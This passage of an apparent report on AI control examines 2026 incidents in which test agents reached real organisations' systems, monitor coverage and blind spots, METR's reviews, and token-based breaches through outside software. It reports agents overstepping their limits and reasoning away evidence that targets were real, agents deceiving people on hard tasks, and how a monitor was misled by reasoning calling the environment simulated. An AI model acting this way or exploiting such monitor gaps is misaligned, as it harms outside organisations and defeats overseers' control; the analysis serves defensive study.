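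An AI reviewer doesn't necessarily do better. When Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the agent's actions. The agent's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in these runs, but an agent trying to mislead a monitor could presumably use its reasoning to greater effect.

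Sampling afterwards also cannot prevent harm that has already happened. In the earlier formula, a 10 per cent sample limits *r* to 0.1, and *s* is zero for any harm completed before the review. The harmful package was available for about an hour, so a monitor would have had to raise the alarm during the run.

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's account of the episode, explains that hacking tests are difficult to monitor in real time because the agents are supposed to attack things, and existing monitoring tools flag most of their legitimate actions. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 141,006 runs would produce about 1,410 false alarms, compared with six real ones.

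For the same reason, Anthropic's July statement that the safeguards on its released models "would have blocked the behaviors identified" is less reassuring than it sounds. The filters against cyberattacks would have blocked the test itself. Anthropic reported in September that they reacted within the first few thousand words, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise.

Outside connections would have been much easier to monitor, though. In an environment that should have no internet access, any connection to an outside address other than the link to the model itself is a fault, so nobody has to judge what the agent intended. An alarm on them would have had almost no false positives, but only if both companies had agreed that the environment was sealed.

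The UK's AI Security Institute had a related problem in the same month. It had deliberately given agents internet access for a test that began on 25 July, and some of them went beyond the permitted systems. According to OpenAI (2026), one of whose models was involved, the institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and the institute identified the activity on 28 July and contained it within roughly an hour of detection. Three days is not especially fast when an agent can do damage in an hour, but it is far better than three months, and the institute had the advantage of knowing there was a connection to watch.

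### Between two companies

The public explanations of the open connection don't quite agree. In July, Anthropic described both a "misunderstanding" with its partner and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. Irregular says that internet access was "unintentionally made available". *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that these tests typically ran with internet access.

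If the source is right, each company may have been following its own understanding of the test, and a page of agreed settings would have exposed the conflict. But if the connection was simply a mistake, the environment would have been connected even with "no internet" written on the page, so only a test of the actual environment catches both problems.

The instructions had a similar gap. Irregular says that the agents received their target's internal addresses and that nobody told them to leave the environment. Anthropic says that its prompt set no limits on where to look. If both statements are true, neither company told the agents to leave the environment or to stay in it. Irregular had also chosen the fictional target company's name, and its background check missed a real website with the same name. The Opus 4.7 runs entered that site.

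In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its systems and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It admits that this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The omission is understandable, because security teams mostly protect what their own company holds, and a test range of invented companies holds nothing worth stealing. But the people at risk were outsiders who did not know a test was taking place.

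Several AI companies used the same partner, Irregular, and so shared the same fault. Sabin reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, and that similar breaches involved models from OpenAI and Meta. Irregular says it notified the relevant companies in late July, and there is no public sign that any of them had noticed before then. OpenAI heard on 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular. Sharing a supplier helped in one respect, because Anthropic's review exposed the problem for the others, but all four companies had been relying on the same unchecked assumption.

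Anthropic now asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Judging by these incidents, a useful check would start with a written list of the connections that should exist. Someone would then have to test for internet access from every machine the agent can reach, because in the research model's case the practice machines had a connection the agent wasn't supposed to have.

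The check would also have to confirm that the task can be completed and that the command for giving up works. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline, as happened in both the January run and the research model's run. Its new rules also require prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

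Checking the environment only when it is built would not be enough. Irregular points out that people constantly register new domain names, so a name that was fictional when an engineer chose it may later belong to somebody. Even a check before each run would have missed one of the faults, because the research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours while the agent was still working.

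All this has to fit into a tight schedule, because Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release, with results due in about 48 to 72 hours. The checks would need to be automatic, and somebody would need the authority to refuse to start a run if a check fails, even when the deadline is close. Anthropic's rules leave most of this work to the partner, but it would be sensible for Anthropic to run the connection test as well, since both companies had previously been wrong about the same fact. Irregular plans to document each set-up jointly with its customers and to revalidate tests before each run, though CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular has given few details of the repairs already made.

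### An operational failure or an alignment failure?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It had some good reasons for this, since the agents had false information about where they were and kept to their assigned task. They also went through a connection that should not have existed, and the incidents would not have happened if it had been closed.

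In its July account, Anthropic also found some reassurance in the differences between the three models, cautiously suggesting that more advanced models might be responding more appropriately. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four runs that the system was real but carried on. Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, where publishing the package would be wrong, but then argued itself out of the idea. The research model, the newest, stopped when it recognised a real company.

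The September assessment largely undermined that suggestion. Anthropic reran the research model from the point where it had stopped, and it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns, though it might have stopped later in some of the others. The good outcome in July may therefore have been luck. The January incident doesn't fit the trend either, because the model that kept trying to give up was the oldest of the four.

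| Model | How its reasoning described the systems it had entered | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise, with a few passing doubts | It used up its allowance of text |
| Opus 4.7 (run studied most closely) | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access to the system |
| Mythos 5 | Simulated, despite strong signs that they were real | The session timed out |
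| Internal research model | Simulated, and finally real | It stopped by itself |

No person or monitor ended any of these four runs.

The most serious evidence against the July reading concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results the agent had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the agent had clearly stated this in its reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but it interpreted them differently once it was committed to a plan.

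Anthropic also replayed the moment before Mythos 5 settled on its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. In about 88 per cent of these replays, up from about 11 per cent, the model said that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped going ahead by the original route only when it was given an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet. A false belief about the environment can't be the whole explanation, because correcting much of that belief barely changed how often the model went ahead.

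Anthropic now says the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuit of a narrow task. It also concedes that it made overly strong claims about what Claude believed, based on what Claude said it believed. The revision deserves some weight because the earlier explanation suited the company better.

Other replays, however, support the operational reading. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's system in about 69 per cent of unaltered replays. Evidence that the company was real hardly changed this rate, but a notice on the system forbidding access cut it to about 23 per cent, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. When its instructions let it give up without penalty, the research model did so every time, within four turns of finding its target offline. Clearer instructions and a way to give up would probably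 have prevented at least some of the harm, even with the same models.

Instructions are an unreliable control, though. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the latest thing it had read, but in 40 per cent if the reminder was three turns old. A run can contain well over a thousand actions, so an instruction in the opening prompt may have little effect by the end.

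The open connection explains how the agents could reach real organisations, and the models' faults help to explain why they carried on once they had. For AI control the connection matters more, because control is supposed to work even when the model behaves badly. But the models' behaviour affects how likely an agent is to make use of the next mistake. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably inflated, because the software running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right whenever they concluded that it was a simulation.

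Anthropic did nearly all of this analysis itself. By 9 September it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff, who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. In October it published a separate, much lighter review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That review was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

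## Monitoring inside the leading AI companies

The failures at OpenAI and Irregular happened during tests. AI companies also use agents for everyday work such as writing code, and conditions for AI control are about as good there as anywhere. The company built the model and can read its reasoning. It employs monitoring specialists and can rewrite its own software when that software makes control harder. An assumption about AI control that fails under these conditions will probably fail in an ordinary company too.

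### The pilot of February and March 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the internal use of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the report, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about what its models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a single model. That suits the question here because some companies may control the same model better than others.

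METR wanted to know whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. This would be the worst kind of inventory failure, because other agents would have launched the ones missing from the inventory.

The agents had some of the necessary ability. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes them finishing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain lasting power.

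The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied. A METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors and found that they were not dependable on their own. However, a monitor that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. Current models have to work through hard problems in readable text, which is equivalent to those notes, so METR thinks they would find it very hard to get past a monitor that reads that text.

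METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February or March, but could not have made it highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running once the company made shutting it down a priority.

That is reassuring only if something prompts the company to investigate. METR's finding suggests that *s* in the earlier formula would be high once people had decided to act, but it doesn't show how long they would take to decide. At OpenAI that summer, the decision took about eight weeks. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its conclusion would soon be out of date. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

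METR acknowledges the pilot's limits. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it says its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced such decisions.

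The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions. But nearly all of these pressures work in the companies' favour, so the report is more likely to overstate the quality of their controls than to understate it. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, so a customer choosing a supplier cannot learn from the report whether one company's monitoring was much poorer than the rest.

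### How much of the agents' activity the monitors cover

At the time of the pilot, OpenAI reviewed its internal coding agents' sessions only after they had ended. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that read the agents' actions and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people.

OpenAI also acknowledged, as IT Brief UK reported, that it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the system missed in open-ended real use. It could measure *d* on a set of known cases but had no reliable figure for its own staff's daily work. The transfer problem from the invoice example therefore also occurred in a company that had built both the agent and the monitor.

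Coverage is easier to measure, and METR has tried to measure it at OpenAI in a separate exercise. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters report of 23 October, gives METR's estimate that about 75 to 94 per cent of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

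If harmful actions were spread evenly over this traffic and the monitor flagged 95 per cent of those it received, it would flag between 71 and 89 per cent of all harmful actions, even if the company knew about every agent. The even spread is a generous assumption, because an agent trying to avoid attention would have reason to prefer the uncovered part. The range is wide because even outside researchers with deep access could say only that the uncovered share was between one-sixteenth and one-quarter.

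Anthropic has had other monitoring gaps besides the tests that it reviewed only by sampling. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists among the company's August disclosures "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". Monitoring and access restrictions both failed in that case, though each is supposed to limit the damage when the other fails. A company might reasonably accept an unmonitored agent that can reach almost nothing, or a closely monitored agent with wide permissions, because one safeguard would still be in place.

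Another disclosure concerned misuse by people rather than agents. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic found a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automated filters), so it retroactively raised one of its risk ratings for chemical and biological weapons. Such a gap can last because a filter that isn't running raises no alerts, which looks the same from the outside as a period in which nothing went wrong.

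### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic disclosed this in a report on the risks from its models between February and July 2026. It raised its rating for harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably help if it existed. The last claim is noticeably weaker than the others. The report calls catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if Anthropic already knows about the misalignment or it appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown, which is the case AI control is meant to address.

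Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

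The reviewers also thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples in the internal version of the report that Anthropic had withheld from the public one.

If the reviewers are right, most of the safety in July came from the models' limited ability rather than from AI control. Limited ability is a good reason to expect no catastrophe, but it stops applying when the next model is better, so a company that is trying to build better models cannot rely on it for long. Monitoring that seemed adequate in July could then prove inadequate even if the monitoring stayed the same.

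Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Their criticism of Anthropic is fairly credible because the company could have suppressed it but did not.

Anthropic had argued in August that its safeguards were solid enough for it to continue without slowing down, and that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as those safeguards worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The disagreement is therefore more about how anyone would know if the safeguards had stopped working than about the level of risk in July.

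Better access for outside assessors might settle that. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic also gave up the right to veto what they publish about risk. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

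Even when assessors get access, the public may not see the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. That reason may well be genuine. Details of a monitoring system are also sensitive, since an agent could learn from them, so future reports on monitoring may likewise give METR's conclusion but little evidence that readers could use to check it.

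### What wider coverage costs OpenAI

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, a stronger model that had not yet been released, the requirement covered all tool use.

The system works in stages to save computing power. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use far more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four automated layers that a case passes through before it reaches a person.

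OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covers (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it). Monitoring a tenth of all inference would therefore add 2 per cent to the total inference compute, and monitoring all of it would add 20 per cent. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has not disclosed the share covered, and a spokesperson said customers would not pay for the monitoring. In an interview quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said only that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring.

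Delays may have been a greater burden than the expense of computing. Immediately after the July intrusion, OpenAI paused the runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. A significant number were still paused on 18 August. The company also had to replace shared services and reduce standing privileges (permissions that an account keeps even when not using them). OpenAI says this work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company with a less urgent reason to act would probably have postponed this work.

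Staffing is the third cost. OpenAI's rule for the most serious alerts allows 30 minutes to raise one and another 30 to rule it out, which depends on staff in the safety, security and research teams who can answer a page at any hour. A week has 168 hours, so keeping even one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, before holidays and illness. On-call rotas are cheaper, but anyone paged at night still has to understand what the agent was doing.

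An hour is also too long for some kinds of harm, as shown by the package that Mythos 5 published. After-the-fact monitoring therefore has to be combined with measures that stop an action before it takes effect. Anthropic's risk report lists its after-the-fact monitoring separately from its "blocking interventions", which include sandboxes, reviews of proposed code changes and classifiers that can block an action.

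### What a company that rents its model could copy

Most companies rent a model from a provider and use it through software that somebody else wrote. They cannot place detectors inside the model and usually see at most a summary of its reasoning, so they cannot use the cheap first stage of OpenAI's system. Instead, a second model would have to read the record of every action. This may cost more or less than 20 per cent, depending on how long the records are and how small a model can do the job.

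Losing the model's reasoning is a serious problem, given how much weight METR puts on it, but monitoring may still work without it. Anthropic's monitor did better on the Mythos 5 transcript without the reasoning. This is only one transcript, but it suggests that a complete record of actions can support a useful monitor, particularly in routine work such as paying invoices, where a reviewer can compare each step with a document.

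The provider can read the agent's reasoning, at least for customers whose data it retains, but it doesn't know which payments a firm has authorised or which employee's account the agent is using. The customer knows these things but can't see the reasoning. Neither can fully replicate the monitoring that an AI company does on its own agents.

| Assumption | What an AI company can do with its own agents | What a company that rents a model can do |
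|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Track the jobs on its own computers | Compare the provider's bills with its list of agents |
| Visibility | Read actions, reasoning and signals inside the model | Read actions, if the software records them |
| Attribution | Replace shared services and credentials | Give each agent its own account, if the software accepts one |
| Containment | Train models without internet access | Restrict the agent's network access and tools |
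| Intervention | Cut off the model's output | Withdraw the agent's credentials |
| Transfer | Test monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks | Repeat the test with the real accounts and logs |

Several of the measures OpenAI listed in August, such as isolated test environments and restricted network and tool access, need no access to the model. The rule about pausing is even easier to copy because it needs only a written instruction and someone with the authority to follow it. A small firm could not staff a 30-minute response at all hours, but it could let the agent work only when someone is there to respond. For invoices, that means office hours and costs very little.

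A firm can also estimate its own coverage without specialist help by comparing the provider's bill, which shows how much the firm's agents used the model, with the monitor's records, which show how much of that use it reviewed. If the records cover two-thirds of the billed use, the other third went unreviewed. The comparison won't reveal an agent inside another supplier's product, because that supplier pays for the model. To avoid an eleven-month silence, staff could regularly send a harmless test case through the monitor and check that the alarm reaches a person.

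The building-supplies firm's harder obstacle is software it did not write. OpenAI could replace a shared service because it controlled its own research environment, though it found the work slow and expensive. The firm can adopt a pausing rule in an afternoon, but if its accounting software doesn't record changes to bank details, only the software vendor can add that feature.

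## Access through outside software and unapproved tools

The building-supplies firm relies on other software companies for features its own software lacks, and some of these companies can also access its data. Its administrators may not know which ones. Employees grant this access themselves, usually in a few seconds, when they connect one piece of software to another.

### How delegated access works

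Take the clerk who clicks "allow" to connect an outside assistant to her mailbox. Agarwal (2026), in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*, describes what happens next if the provider is Google. Google issues an access token and a refresh token for that one application, and the company behind the application stores both on its own servers. The access token usually works for about an hour. The refresh token lets the application get a new one each time, without asking her again. This is delegated access: the clerk has passed some of her own permissions to a program. (Most services use a standard called OAuth for this, so news reports often refer to "OAuth tokens".)

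This design is better than the old practice of giving the other program your password. But the assistant never appears in the firm's directory, and it can now read her mail at any hour. If the assistant is an agent, it runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier chooses the model, the instructions and any monitor.

Here, one missing entry in the directory undermines three protections that a firm might consider separate: inventory, containment and intervention. Inventory fails because nobody at the firm has listed the assistant. Containment fails because the traffic runs directly between the supplier and the email provider, so restrictions on the firm's own network don't affect it. Intervention is limited because the firm cannot stop the agent itself. It can only withdraw the token, and only if somebody knows the token exists.

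SecurityBrief UK notes that these connections often persist long after an employee sets them up, largely invisible to central security teams. The supplier also collects tokens from all its customers. Arcade, which sells security products for agents, compares such a supplier to a vault because a single break-in exposes every company connected to it.

### The Drift breach of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many companies that used Drift had linked it to their customer databases, hosted by Salesforce. In August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from these databases. The Hacker News (2025) reports Google's figure of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, which counts all those exposed, whether or not they are known to have lost data. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted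 by attack spree* is consistent with this figure.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's investigators, dates the theft from 8 August to at least 18 August. It does not say who first noticed the theft, or how. Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August, according to Field Effect, a security company. On 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

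Revoking the tokens centrally protected hundreds of companies at once, including any that had forgotten they had the connection. It also cut off every customer's chat tool from its database, whether or not the thieves had accessed it. Salesforce then disabled its other integrations with Salesloft.

Even so, the revocation was incomplete. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens, apparently eight days after the Salesforce tokens were revoked, and told all Drift customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Until then, a company that used Drift only with email could reasonably have concluded from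 the earlier advice that it did not need to act.

Revoking a token doesn't take back the information someone has already obtained with it. Larsen and colleagues believe the thieves mainly wanted credentials, because the thieves searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other services. Each affected company therefore had to search its own customer records for credentials, replace any it found and check whether anyone had used them. It also had to ask Salesforce exactly which queries the thieves had run on the database.

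A monitor that read only the customer's own agents would have missed the theft, because those agents weren't involved. A company that had bought Drift presumably knew it had Drift, so this was not necessarily an inventory failure. In the earlier formula, *k* could have been one, but *r* was zero for that monitor. The evidence was in Salesforce's logs, which were intact, and Google advised customers to check them for unusual activity by the account Drift used. A monitor on those logs might well have caught the theft, because a chat tool presumably looks up one customer at a time and has little reason to export thousands.

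The Drift breach was an ordinary theft by people, with no sign that Drift's model did anything wrong. It is still relevant to AI control because a token works the same way for anyone who holds it, and a supplier's agent may be able to use it without stealing anything. An agent with bad goals would then already have the access the thieves had to steal, though the supplier's software may let it use only some of the token's permissions. The breach is good evidence of how much an outside agent could reach and how long a company might take to notice, but it is no evidence of how likely an agent is to misuse its access.

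### One employee's AI tool at Vercel

Unlike Drift's customers, who had chosen Drift, Vercel, a cloud company that hosts websites and applications, had no contract with the supplier that exposed it in 2026. Vercel (2026) confirms in its security bulletin that the incident began at Context.ai, an outside company whose AI tool one Vercel employee was using. After a break-in at Context.ai, the attacker took over the employee's work account, used it to reach Vercel's internal systems and read settings that some customers had stored.

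Vercel calls these settings "non-sensitive", which is slightly misleading. The term means that customers had not marked them as sensitive, so Vercel's systems could display them in plain text. The settings could still include database passwords and keys to other services, and Vercel told customers to replace any such secrets as a priority.

According to Context.ai's *Security Update*, at least one Vercel employee apparently signed up for its AI Office Suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant these permissions for the company's Google accounts. Context.ai has an interest in pointing to Vercel's settings, but its explanation fits what Vercel has published. The tool was probably shadow AI, although a manager may have approved it informally.

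The warning came late because no single company had all the facts. Context.ai had dealt with a break-in in March but realised only in April, after Vercel shared information, that the intruder had probably also taken customers' tokens. Trend Micro, a security company, dates the first use of the Vercel employee's token to March, so Context.ai didn't know about the theft for weeks. Vercel, the company at risk, was not on Context.ai's list of business customers.

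Trend Micro also lists a report that OpenAI warned a Vercel customer about a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's bulletin. If the report is right, an outside company noticed a sign of the problem before the public knew about it. But the report is based on one customer's social media post, and Vercel may already have been investigating by then.

Here too, a monitor for Vercel's own agents would have shown nothing, because Context.ai's tool would not have been on Vercel's list of agents and activity from the hijacked account would have appeared under the employee's name. General logs were more useful. When Vercel widened its search of them in April, it found a few more compromised accounts, as well as some whose compromise seemed to have a different cause.

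Vercel also published the identifier of Context.ai's application so that administrators elsewhere could check for it. It estimated that the compromise might affect hundreds of users across many organisations. It closed the incident on 16 October, 180 days after the first bulletin. Customers have to do much of the work in a case like this. Vercel warned them that deleting a project or even a whole account would not be enough, since a stolen database password works until someone changes it.

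### Cathedral's agents at Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to test Anthropic's security under a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral says the agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to sensitive information through other companies' business software (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). The information included meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

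Anthropic confirms that the researchers got into a "limited set" of its sales, HR and IT systems, which held some business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. It says the researchers did not reach users' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also says that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

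Both companies' timings can be true, and comparing them is more informative than the 12 hours alone. Anthropic's own software withstood several days of attempts, but attempts on its suppliers' software succeeded in less than a day.

Chowdhary (2026) notes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that nobody has named the suppliers or the flaws, so it is unclear whether access tokens played any part. The case resembles the other two more broadly in that the safety of Anthropic's data depended on software that Anthropic didn't write and couldn't repair.

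Anthropic responded much faster than the companies in the earlier cases. "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us," a spokesperson said, adding that the company cut off access "the same day". The agents had already reached the salaries and the messages by then. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, also quotes the company as having no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws. The spokesperson's statement doesn't make clear how much of the activity the monitoring flagged, or whether "the same day" means the day of the first alert or the day of Cathedral's report.

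According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s report, Anthropic informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it. Disabling software is a strong intervention, but it works only if the company can do without that software for a while. The building-supplies firm could manage for a few days without a sales tool, but not without its accounting system.

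Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the findings are. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Both companies have an interest in how the findings are received, since Cathedral sells security tools to governments and companies and would gain from an alarming result, while Anthropic would gain from a mild one. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, read the draft report at the newspaper's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

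If Anthropic is right that Cathedral's disclosure was incomplete, the list of what the agents did not reach must be based on logs, possibly including the suppliers' logs. The list is probably most reliable for the weights and source code, assuming Anthropic stores and logs those itself.

A monitor on Anthropic's own agents would have missed Cathedral's agents, which came from outside the company, but Anthropic's general security monitoring detected them. The result also matters for Anthropic's internal agents. They probably start with more access than an outsider has, so one with bad goals might have found the same routes. The agent monitor would then have had a record of that agent's actions and might have caught the attempt early. This is a reason to keep both kinds of monitoring, because each covers intruders that the other could miss.

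### What token lists, expiry and approval can repair

Companies usually respond to incidents like these with some combination of a token inventory, expiry dates and central approval. Each measure would have helped in at least one of the three cases, but not in all of them.

A token inventory lists every token that employees and administrators have granted, the application that holds it, its permissions and when the application last used it. Administrators can often get much of this from the email or database provider, which has a record of the tokens it issued. With this list, a company could have checked in minutes whether Vercel's warning about Context.ai applied to it. It could also have seen on 28 August that it had connected Drift to its email. Administrators may also find unregistered agents by comparing the list with the register of approved agents.

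But the list shows only that a supplier holds a token, not whether the supplier uses an agent, has passed the data to another company or has had the token stolen. It also leaves out tools that employees use through personal accounts, and the passwords that people have typed into customer records.

Expiry dates help with forgotten tokens. Suppose employees must reapprove each connection every *L* days, their approvals are spread evenly over time, and the application can't renew its own access. The chance that a stolen token still works *t* days after the theft is then 1 − *t*/*L*, and zero once *t* reaches *L*.

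| Employee must approve again every | Still works after 1 day | Still works after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 99% | 89% |
| 30 days | 97% | 67% |
| 7 days | 86% | 0% |

Requiring employees to reapprove a tool every week would do little against a thief who copies everything on the first day. It would do even less if the thief remained inside the supplier's systems, because each new approval would supply another token. Expiry is more useful when an employee tries a tool once and forgets it. With a 30-day limit, a tool abandoned in January would have no working token to steal in March. This might have protected Vercel if its employee had already stopped using Context.ai. The limit has to apply to the refresh token, since access tokens already expire quickly.

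Weekly approval also takes up users' attention. Someone with 15 connected tools would get about 780 requests a year and would soon click "allow" without reading them.

Central approval means that an employee can't connect an outside tool until an administrator agrees. It is the measure most likely to have prevented the Vercel incident, which depended on one employee being able to grant all the access. It would not have blocked Drift, which companies had bought deliberately, or the business software at Anthropic. An administrator can't know in advance that a reputable supplier will later be breached.

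The approver can, however, reduce what the supplier gets. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide to agents for heads of security, recommends asking what untrusted content an agent reads, what actions it can take, and on whose behalf. The Drift breach offers some evidence that narrow permissions work. Google says that the stolen email tokens could open only the accounts specifically connected to Drift, not others in the same company. But Vercel's incident also began with a single account, which led to much wider access. An approver has to consider what the employee can reach as well as the permissions the tool requests.

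| Measure | Drift's customers | Vercel | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token inventory | Faster search for affected connections | Would have revealed the connection, if someone had checked | Unclear, because the flaws are not public |
| Expiry | Little help while Drift was in use | Some help if the employee had stopped using the tool | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Central approval | Narrower permissions | Could have blocked the connection | Perhaps less data in the suppliers' software |

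If approval takes three weeks, employees will use tools without it. The clerk could forward supplier emails to an AI assistant on her personal account, and the firm would then have no token to list or revoke. A short list of pre-approved tools would probably prevent more of this than a stricter rule.

A company can also limit what a token can do after approval, if the software that holds the data allows it. The building-supplies firm might let an outside assistant read 200 customer records an hour, which is plenty for answering questions. At that rate, copying a million records would take nearly seven months. The limit would apply equally to a thief, a faulty program and an agent with bad goals, so the firm would not need to know which one was using the token.

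## Coding agents that act with an employee's permissions

A coding agent often runs with its user's existing access, so it needs no special access. When an engineer starts one on her laptop, it can use the logins and tokens stored there. In three accidents between July 2025 and April 2026, none of which involved an attacker, an agent deleted part of a working system using either a person's permissions or a connection it shared with a live app.

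### SaaStr's code freeze, July 2025

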